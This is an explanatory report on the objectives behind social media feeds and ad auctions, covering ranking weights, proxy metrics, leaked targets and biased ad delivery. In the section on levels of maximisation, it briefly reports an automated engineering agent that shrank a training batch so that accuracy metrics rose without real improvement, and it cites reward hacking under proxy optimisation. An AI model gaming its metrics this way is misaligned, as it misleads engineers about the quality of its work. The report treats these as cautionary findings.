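# What Recommender and Advertising Systems Are Set to Maximise, and Whether the Public Should Decide

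## How a chosen goal becomes a ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each person sees on a website or app, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page. Advertising systems similarly choose and order paid messages. Engineers build both to maximise a measurable quantity, called the system's objective function. Someone at the company chooses that quantity, and on the largest platforms the choice affects what billions of people read and watch.

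People disagree about what these systems maximise in practice and who should decide what they maximise. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that the decision should be made democratically, and others disagree. Both questions are hard to understand without knowing how a system turns a chosen goal into a ranking.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

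Most large systems share a basic design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) sets out in simplified form. Moderators and automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this person at this moment.

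One example is the social network X, which released code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the documentation supplied with the code (X, 2026), the candidates for the feed are recent posts by accounts the person follows and posts from the rest of the network that a model selects using the person's past activity.

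Next, a statistical model estimates how likely the person is to act on each candidate in various ways. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that the model in effect works out how similar people behaved towards similar posts. It needs no theory of what makes a post good. Narayanan puts the chance that a person engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are rough, but across millions of people they still sort content effectively.

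The software then combines the predictions into one number per post, the ranking score. X's formula is a common one:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post that the person would probably report sinks.

Most systems adjust the order after sorting by score, a step called re-ranking. X, for example, lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one account cannot fill the feed. Companies also use re-ranking to bring in business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetisation, according to *E2E-GRec* (2025), a technical paper on recommender training. The scoring formula may therefore leave out part of the objective.

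Finally, the app records what the person did, and engineers use those records to retrain the model. But a post that nobody saw leaves no record of how people would have reacted. Kasy describes the same problem at a bank, which learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Recommender systems deal with this by sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain, which loses some engagement now but provides evidence for later.

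### Two posts and one weight

Suppose two posts compete for the top of someone's feed. Post A is a photograph of a friend's dog, and the model predicts a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is a complaint about parking charges, with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. The company gives likes a weight of 1 and must choose a weight for replies.

| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
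|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |

The order reverses at a weight of 3, where 0.10 + 0.01w equals 0.04 + 0.03w, even though the predictions are the same in every row. A better model would estimate those four probabilities more accurately, but it would not determine how many likes a reply is worth. That weight is a value judgement, even if the person who set it thought of it as tuning.

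Engineers can use data to set the weight by testing several values and keeping the one that brings the most people back the next month. But someone still has to choose return visits as the measure over alternatives such as how people feel about the time they spent.

Engineers still choose weights in newer designs, but the weights are less visible because they are in the training formula instead of the sorting formula. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a single model that generates recommendations directly instead of using a staged pipeline. A learned "preference score", which varies from person to person, replaces the old hand-tuned sum. Engineers train that score on a weighted mix of clicks, likes, long views and other actions, and they adjust the weights to favour particular actions.

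### Four things that "maximise" can mean

People who argue about what a feed maximises are often talking about different quantities. The lowest-level quantity is prediction error, which training minimises. Kasy writes it as E[l(g(X), Y)], where X is what the system knows about the person and the item, g(X) is its prediction, Y is what then happened, l is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average over new cases. Even if a model predicted every click correctly, the company would still need a separate objective to decide which actions to encourage. Kasy's example is E[h(X)·(Y − c)], where h(X) is 1 if the system acts and 0 if it does not, and c is the threshold an outcome must pass to be worth acting on. Prediction provides an estimate of Y but not the value of c.

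Measured accuracy can also rise without the recommender getting better. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes an automated agent that engineers used to improve a recommender. The model learned by picking the right item out of the others in its training batch. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, which left fewer wrong items to rule out. The metrics went up although the model was no better at matching people with items, and the engineers reversed the change once they noticed.

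The second level is the ranking score, which is the weighted sum in the two-post example. The third is the launch metric, which a company uses to decide whether to keep a change. Companies usually measure it with an A/B test, in which a random share of users receives the new version, the rest keep the old one, and analysts compare the groups. Often a change must also stay within limits called guardrails, such as a maximum loss of revenue. The company's aim is above all of these levels, and may be revenue, growth, influence or, for a public broadcaster, some civic purpose.

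Google engineers Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate these levels in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, their account of YouTube. The ranking model trains on an engineered reward, while live experiments measure a separate set of "north star" business metrics. They call the link between the two "not guaranteed" because a model can get better at predicting a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied. In their system, AI agents now propose new reward definitions to improve the business metrics, but the agents do not choose those metrics. Their instructions list the metrics in order of importance, together with guardrails.

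In Kuaishou's experiments, the choice of reward changed which measures improved. When engineers rewarded the model for predicted viewing alone, one version beat the company's older system by 3.17% on watch time and 0.39% on time in the app. But the number of videos people viewed fell by 9.87%, compared with 4.18% for the same model without the reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* acknowledges that longer viewing does not by itself mean better recommendations. Switching the reward to the broader preference score raised all three measures, by less than 1% each. If Kuaishou had looked only at watch time, it would have had reason to prefer the narrower reward.

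The launch metric is also only loosely tied to the company's aim. A subscription service wants people to stay subscribed, but hardly any single change to a recommender affects cancellations enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) proposes that Netflix judge each change by a·P + (1 − a)·Y, where P is the measured effect on something sensitive, such as engagement, and Y is the effect on retention. The best value of a, the weight on the sensitive measure, depends on the size of the test. With Chou's simulation settings, it is about 0.93 when each group has 1,000 people and about 0.11 when each has 20,000, so the same firm with the same aim would weigh the two effects differently in small and large experiments. The firm also can't simply look for a sensitive measure that tracks the goal closely, because *Pareto optimal proxy metrics*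 (2023) finds that the more readily a measure responds in the short run, the less well it detects movement in the long-run goal.

Short A/B tests can also mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year, as Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A/B tests cannot detect some effects however long they run, because the method assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users receive. If a ranking change damaged an election, people in both groups would live with the result, so comparing the groups would not show the damage.

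A claim about one level therefore doesn't settle the others. A company could truthfully state that revenue has no place in its ranking score and still reject every change that costs it revenue. A platform that lives on advertising doesn't necessarily sort posts by advertising income; Stray and colleagues note that ad-funded services often run separate systems for content and for ads, with different objectives. Experts can seem to contradict each other when they describe different levels. A lecture in the University of Toronto's *Recommender System Objectives* treats engagement as a business measure for judging changes, which no learning algorithm directly optimises as far as the lecturer knows. Stray and colleagues put predicted engagement at the core of the ranking score. They can both be right, since the lecture is about the launch metric and the survey is about the score. Any answer also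 goes out of date as targets change. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of engineering, lists shifting business objectives among the reasons an industrial recommender's target drifts.

### Proxies and preferences

Most of these quantities are proxies, measurable things that stand in for something wanted but hard to measure, as exam marks stand in for learning. The usual proxy in a feed is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. According to Narayanan, engagement dominates because nobody can trace how showing one post affects a company's revenue years later, whereas the company can immediately record whether a person reacted to each post.

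Early recommender systems asked people to rate what they saw. GroupLens, which filtered discussion posts in the 1990s, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Too few people gave ratings, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a workshop of researchers, product managers and civil society groups. Behavioural data is plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million records.

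The change replaced one kind of evidence about people's wishes with another. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do. Economists often trust revealed preferences more, because people can say they want something without acting on it. But the inference from actions can be wrong, for reasons that Stray and colleagues say include cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. A person may linger on an infuriating video and regret it ten minutes later, but the log will record only the time they spent on it. Surveys are also flawed, because few people answer them, wording sways the results, and respondents like to look good.

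Some platforms use both surveys and behaviour to rank posts. They train a model to predict how a person would answer a survey question about a post. They then give this prediction a weight, as they do the predicted clicks and likes, and add it to the post's ranking score. Researchers have also studied ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead of engagement, as in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*.

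A proxy can be right on average and still fail once a system optimises strongly for it. If a thousand videos each deserve 5 out of 10, the proxy's scores might be off by up to 2 points either way, with errors that cancel out. Sorting by the proxy then puts the videos with the most inflated scores at the top, where they score close to 7 but are still worth 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally, for language models, that optimisation concentrates on cases where the proxy's error is large and positive, so accuracy in ordinary cases does little to prevent the failure.

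People who make content adapt as well. Once a platform rewards clicks, some publishers write headlines that attract clicks but disappoint readers. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its meaning when people make it a target. Partnership on AI cites clickbait as an example of the gap between what users value and what they click.

Detecting the failure requires a second measurement, independent of the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy alongside a fall in independently assessed performance as a signal of over-optimisation, and adds that an exploit can also raise the proxy without changing performance. Something close to this milder case happened at Kuaishou, where a change in training raised the model's predicted-viewing reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, below the 0.1% the company counts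 as statistically significant. Its engineers blamed a poorly defined reward and called the result "slight reward hacking".

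## What feeds and recommenders are built to maximise

Outsiders can learn from published code, leaked or court-released documents, and company statements what a platform maximises. Published code can give the exact scoring formula, provided the company runs that code. Internal documents record what managers measured and rewarded at a particular time, often years ago. Company statements are the most current and usually the vaguest, although executives who mislead investors or a court risk penalties. X is the only major network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so its ranking score is the best documented.

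### X: from hidden weights to published ones

Twitter, as X was then called, first released ranking code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called it the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter kept the weights outside the code because engineers change them so often, and published them in a separate file.

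That file changed within days. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reported that in the first version a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to was worth 75. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) reported that Twitter's engineers replaced these numbers, which they said were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive. In the second version a reply was worth 13.5 retweets, so a reference to "Twitter's 2023 weights" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

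The 2023 code also gave a rare look at the launch metrics. Twitter was tracking how its changes affected lists of prominent Democratic and Republican accounts and Elon Musk's own experience of the site. It fed this data to the experimentation platform that staff had used to decide which changes to keep. Messing saw a risk that making equal treatment of the two parties' accounts a condition for launching changes could block a safety feature that catches more rule-breaking on one side. Twitter soon deleted the code that collected the data.

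X replaced this system and published code for the new one on 20 January 2026, with a large update on 15 May. Both releases contained the formula described earlier but not the weights, which were in a settings module that X had not included (helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*). X's documentation listed 15 predicted actions, but nisalrenuja (2026) counted 22 in the May code.

X published its signal weights on 13 August 2026. The release included the parameters that set these weights and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares the main weights listed in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) with those in the second version from 2023.

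| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 (second version) | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Send by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
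| Mute the author | not listed | −58.8 |
| Block the author | not listed | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Between the two dates, X gave less weight to conversation and more to sharing. For most of 2026 nobody outside the company could have known this, because the published formula could equally describe a feed that favours arguments or one that favours posts people send to their friends.

The missing numbers can change which post comes first, as the earlier example of the dog photograph and the parking complaint shows. At the August weights, the photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10 and the complaint scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17, so the complaint comes first. But according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when its author and the viewer follow each other. If the viewer has this mutual follow with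 the dog's owner but not with the complainer, the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25 and comes first.

The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, so comparing them also requires knowing how likely each action is. After the release, many people simply divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X puts the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the average chance of a like. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds, or a little under half. The large negative weight mostly makes up for the rarity of reports. Similarly, the weight of 20 for copying a link may move few posts if people rarely copy links.

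The formula now also includes time spent. In 2023 Narayanan noted that Twitter did not seem to predict whether people would pause on a post. He approved, because rewarding pauses promotes things people stare at but would never choose to share. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a later version of the old code already included such a prediction among its thirteen. In the August 2026 settings, each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004. Ten expected seconds therefore add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like, and most posts have a much lower chance than that. JOPR cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

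X then adjusts the scores for reasons other than engagement. It multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and for replies and reposts from accounts they do follow. It can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The last step spreads similar posts apart, giving up some predicted engagement for variety. These steps may increase engagement in the long run, since a network needs new authors, but they aren't part of the weighted sum.

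The published weights also go out of date. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that by December 2026 the "not interested" weight had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the like weight from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty had therefore grown by 29% but fallen from about 86 times the like weight to 79 times. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that X does not count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. The public code does not include the final switch for that rule, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

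X still withholds the trained ranking model, the instructions it gives its AI content classifiers and the auction that selects ads, according to an anonymous guide to the code repository, *What's missing* (2026). Without the trained model, outsiders cannot calculate why a given person saw a given post. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that X runs it. Musk said in July 2026 that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Researchers can also test the feed by looking at what it shows people. One such study found that X put engagement above all else, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

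Musk gave a different aim in January 2025, when he wrote that X's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". He complained that negative posts raised the time people spent but not the time they were glad to have spent. None of the main published weights is for regret. The closest are the penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports, which apply only when a person minds something enough to act on it.

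### Facebook: points for interaction

Facebook has not published its weights, and the best-known figures come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and gave to journalists and US authorities in 2021. The figures concern a change that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018, when he said product teams would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and instead aim for "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

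The documents show how Facebook turned that phrase into a number. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, 2021) that a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare thirty. Facebook then adjusted the total according to how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, four long comments on a post were worth more than a hundred likes, whether the commenters were congratulating the author or arguing with each other.

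The memos also show that comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017 and that staff were worried, so the change had a commercial purpose as well as the one Zuckerberg gave publicly. The company also used the total to decide whether to launch product changes. In 2020 staff proposed to stop ranking posts higher for being likely to set off a chain of reshares. An internal note recorded that Zuckerberg would not approve a wide rollout if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

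The weight on the angry emoji has the clearest history. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post traced it through the same documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). From 2017, every reaction emoji counted as much as five likes. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and one document recorded no effect on how active they were. The extra weight on anger had therefore brought Facebook no benefit, at least on the measures it tracked.

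This description is now out of date, because feeds at Meta, Facebook's parent company, have since filled with recommended video from strangers. When a US federal judge ruled in Meta's favour in a monopoly case in November 2025, he noted that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. A formula based on interaction between friends would apply to little of what such a feed shows. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in January 2025 that the signals that mattered most there were watch time, likes and sends. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a single quarter. Companies choose which results to publicise, so this doesn't prove that time is the launch metric, but it does show that Meta measures time spent and counts a rise as success.

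### YouTube: clicks, minutes, then surveys

YouTube's public account of its recommender comes mostly from its engineers. At first the system recommended the videos people were most likely to click. In 2012 YouTube switched to maximising watch time, because maximising clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google, explains how the ranking worked after that. The engineers trained a model to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones, but gave each click a weight equal to the minutes watched. The odds that such a model learns are

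odds = (total minutes watched) / (number of times shown without a click)

When clicks are rare, this ratio of minutes watched to showings without a click is close to the expected minutes of viewing each time YouTube shows the video. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a lurid thumbnail, and 60 people click but leave after half a minute. That is 30 minutes watched and 940 showings without a click, a ratio of about 0.03. The second gets 20 clicks of five minutes each, so its ratio is 100/980, or about 0.10. The lurid video ranks first by clicks but second by expected watch time. According to the paper, engineers kept adjusting the final objective in live tests.

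Watch time is also a flawed measure, because people sit through things they later wish they hadn't. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, described how the company tries to correct for this. YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts the ratings everyone else would give, and engineers check it against survey answers they kept out of its training.

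Goodrow's account shows that satisfaction has some weight but not how much, so nobody outside YouTube can tell whether a predicted five-star rating counts for more than ten extra minutes of viewing. The 2026 paper by YouTube engineers discussed earlier doesn't give the weight either.

### TikTok: coming back and staying

The most direct statement of a goal comes from an internal TikTok document called "TikTok Algo 101". Ben Smith of The New York Times obtained it and described it in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021). Its authors, engineers in Beijing, gave the ultimate goal as adding daily active users. To get there they optimised two related measures, retention, meaning whether a person comes back, and time spent. They wrote out a simplified score for each video:

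score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to that outcome. X uses the same weighted sum, but here viewing time is a full term. The document covers three of the levels set out earlier: growth is the company's aim, retention and time are the measures of progress, and the sum is the ranking score. The document omits the values of V, just as X's weights were missing until August 2026.

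TikTok says on its help page that the feed reflects a person's interactions, information about the video and some account settings, and that for most people interactions such as time spent watching generally count for more. This is consistent with the leaked formula but doesn't mention retention. The leak is five years old, and TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture in January 2026, so we can't tell from it how the American feed works today.

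### Targets for time spent

A score that includes viewing time doesn't prove that managers set out to increase it. Targets do, and several have come out.

YouTube disclosed its target in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018). In 2012, the company set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day within four years, and it did so in October 2016.

Meta's goals for time spent came out in lawsuits over harm to young users. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Instagram's teams did not have goals to maximise time in the app. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. Jurors also saw an internal document with "milestones" for Instagram that had average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg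 testified that Meta used to set such goals and had since changed its approach, and that the milestones were a way for management to check on progress.

The emails show that Meta once had time-spent targets. The milestones are harder to interpret, because a forecast and a target can look identical on a slide. To tell which these were, we would need to know whether anyone's bonus, or any decision to launch a feature, depended on reaching 46 minutes.

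Documents about TikTok show the company weighing time spent on the app against public trust. They became public in October 2024, when reporters found that faulty redactions in a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general could be read, and National Public Radio described the contents. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company's main measure of the tool's success was whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok, so it did not treat this result as a failure. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging pages from millions, so such documents can prove that a target or test existed, but not how typical it was.

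### When the customer pays a subscription

A subscription service earns nothing extra from another hour of viewing, but it loses customers who decide it isn't worth the fee, so it should have more reason to maximise retention than viewing time. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then executives at Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the company judged changes by whether members stayed. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved more than a billion dollars a year, mainly by reducing cancellations.

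The contrast is smaller in practice. Retention hardly changes in most experiments, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also used viewing time, which they had found was strongly correlated with retention. In April 2024 Netflix told shareholders that it regarded time spent as its best proxy for customer satisfaction. It has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since 2022, which gives it a direct interest in subscribers watching for longer.

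Spotify also has mixed revenue, mostly from subscriptions and the rest from ads on its free service. Its researchers have gone further in replacing the short-term measure. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), by Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao, describes a podcast recommender that ranks shows by an estimate of how much listening a first play will lead to over the following months. In live tests it did substantially better on long-term listening than a system trained on immediate reactions. The measure is still listening time, but a show that someone tries once and drops now counts for little. An ad-funded service could rank the same way, so a company's source of revenue doesn't determine what its recommender maximises.

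### The claim to optimise long-term value

The companies usually reply that they don't try to maximise the time people spend on their apps. They say they try to be useful over the long term, and that people who regret their time on an app eventually leave it. There is some evidence that they will give up engagement for this. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. In Doerr's book, Goodrow recounts that YouTube stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos and watch time fell by half a percent. The company kept the change, and three months later watch time had recovered and gone higher.

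Goodrow's story supports the reply only in part, because YouTube's evidence that it had served viewers well was that they watched more. "Long-term value" can mean value to the company, which retention and lifetime revenue measure well, or value to the user. The two differ for anyone who keeps returning out of habit or because their friends are there.

A company could check whether the second meaning holds by giving a random group of users a feed with less weight on engagement for a year or more, and periodically asking both groups how worthwhile they find their feed. If the ordinary feed serves people's long-term interests, the group that kept it should rate it as more worthwhile, as well as use the app more. Outside researchers would have to choose the questions in advance and publish the answers whatever they were.

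Records of which tested changes a platform launched would be even stronger evidence of what it maximises. Every large platform runs experiments in which time spent and surveyed satisfaction move in opposite directions. A company that optimises for its users would reject many changes that raise time spent but lower satisfaction, and keep many that do the reverse. Platforms have these decisions and the measured effects on file, but the public has seen only scattered examples, such as the angry emoji and the reshare proposal at Facebook.

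## What advertising systems maximise

Ad systems, like feeds, rank items by a score built from predicted actions. The company that runs a feed decides how much each action, such as a reply, adds to the score, but in an ad system the advertisers set these weights. Each advertiser names a price for the action it wants, and the platform multiplies that price by the chance that the viewer will take the action.

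### The auction behind each ad

Whenever an app has room for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction among all the ads whose permitted audience includes the person looking at the screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule by which Meta picks the winner:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

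The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a viewer is to do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking or buying. Ad quality is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's text and images are.

| | Bid per purchase | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | $10 | 1% | $0.10 | $0.02 | $0.12 |
| Ad 2 | $30 | 0.3% | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.10 |

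Ad 1 wins, although its advertiser bids a third as much per purchase. Ad 2's advertiser would have to bid about $36.70 to tie.

Preferring the ad that is more likely to work usually earns the platform more money too. If both shops paid their full bids, a thousand showings of Ad 1 would bring in about $100 and a thousand of Ad 2 about $90. But the quality term can make the less profitable ad win. If Meta valued Ad 2's quality at $0.04, Ad 2 would win with a total of $0.13, and Meta would expect to earn a cent less from the showing. The size of the quality term determines how much money the platform will give up to spare people a bad ad. Choosing that size is a value judgement, like choosing the weight on a reply in a feed, and the advertiser has no say in it.

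Google's equivalent on its search pages is a score called Ad Rank. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors but no formula: the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, how close the competition is, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. In Google's example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 0 to appear at all, so the first two appear above the results, the next two appear lower down and the last three don't appear. The thresholds are higher for lower-quality ads, according to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, so Google will turn down some bids even when there are no competing bids.

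The winner often pays less than it bid. A common auction design charges the winner just enough to match the runner-up's total value. Under that rule, the first shop would pay $8 per purchase, because $8 × 1% + $0.02 equals $0.10, the total value of Ad 2. If Meta valued the shop's ad quality at $0.03 instead of $0.02, the shop would pay only $7. Google similarly tells advertisers that better ads often cost less per click.

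Each auction maximises an estimate of what showing an ad is worth to the advertiser, plus an allowance for quality. This total is related to the platform's revenue but not identical to it. It is further from the viewer's interest, which counts only through the quality allowance and the chance that the viewer will act. If a viewer buys a product and regrets it, the system has still done what the advertiser paid for.

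### What the advertiser chooses and what the platform chooses

The advertiser supplies the ad, sets the budget, limits the audience and names the action it wants. The choice of action also affects who sees the ad. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an app maker that can pay about $10 for a thousand daily views or $10 for each installation. If the app maker asks for installations, Meta looks for the people most likely to install the app.

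The platform predicts the action rate, scores the quality and sets the price rule. It also decides who within the permitted audience sees the ad, which is called ad delivery, so the advertiser may be surprised by who sees it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ad's budget generally can't cover everyone in its audience, so Facebook chooses among them in a way that serves both the advertiser's stated goal and its own goals, such as the time people spend on the platform. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) notes that platforms also sometimes pass over an advertiser that has just won an auction for the same viewer, and may spread a budget over the whole campaign.

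### How skew arises without intent

Suppose an employer advertises a job to both men and women, and showing the ad is worth $0.10 whoever the viewer is. Many other advertisers want to reach young women, so the best rival ad is worth $0.11 when the viewer is a young woman and $0.09 otherwise. The job ad loses every auction for a young woman and wins all the others, although neither the employer nor the platform set out to exclude anyone. An employer willing to pay 20% more would win every auction. In practice, rival bids vary from minute to minute, so young women would see fewer of these job ads rather than none.

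Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern in a field test. Their ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics was intended to be gender-neutral, but it reached fewer women than men. The campaign covered 191 countries and the gap was about 20%, according to the Lazaridis Institute's summary of the study, *Can an advertising algorithm lead to gender-based discrimination?* Women aged 25 to 34 cost more to reach because so many advertisers wanted to reach them, so a system that bought the most views for the money bought more views by men. Women were not less likely to click, they did not use social media less, and the algorithm had not picked up local prejudice from each country's users. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other major platforms.

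Ali and colleagues tested for this price effect by running identical Facebook ads, aimed at the same audience, with different budgets. The share of men among the people reached fell from more than 55% with very low budgets to less than 45% with high budgets.

They also found a second cause, which applies even when rivals bid the same for men and women. Suppose the employer bids $10 per application, and the platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will apply. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth $0.12 for each man and $0.08 for each woman. If rival ads are worth $0.10 for everyone, only men see the employer's ad, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

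To study predictions, the researchers targeted the same audience with different ads. They ran hundreds of ads on Facebook for a little over $8,500. Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to audiences that were over 80% male and cosmetics ads to audiences that were over 90% female. The system might have been adjusting to who clicked. To test this, the researchers made the images more than 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the image data. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" squares differently. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software had probably classified each image and predicted its audience.

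The pattern held for job ads, which all had identical targeting and ran with Facebook set to seek clicks. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Ali and colleagues chose these ads themselves and caution that they can't say how job ads in general are delivered. But the experiment shows that neutral targeting does not guarantee neutral delivery.

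Predictions also affect what advertisers pay. If the platform predicts that one group is half as likely as another to respond to an ad, the advertiser must bid twice as much to get the same score, again leaving quality aside. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a political campaign's costs depended on whether Facebook judged that its politics matched the audience's. Two candidates could therefore pay very different amounts to reach the same voters at the same time, and each would pay more to reach people who didn't already share their politics.

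### Audits since 2024

Meta has changed its system since these studies, partly because of a 2022 settlement with the US government over housing ads. Newer audits have examined whether the skew persists and what trade-offs removing it involves.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied Google Search ads that a US state agency used to promote a website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. For 31 weeks in 2024, its marketing contractor ran two campaigns that differed only in their goal. One was set to maximise clicks, and the other was set to maximise conversions, which here meant second clicks on useful links within the site.

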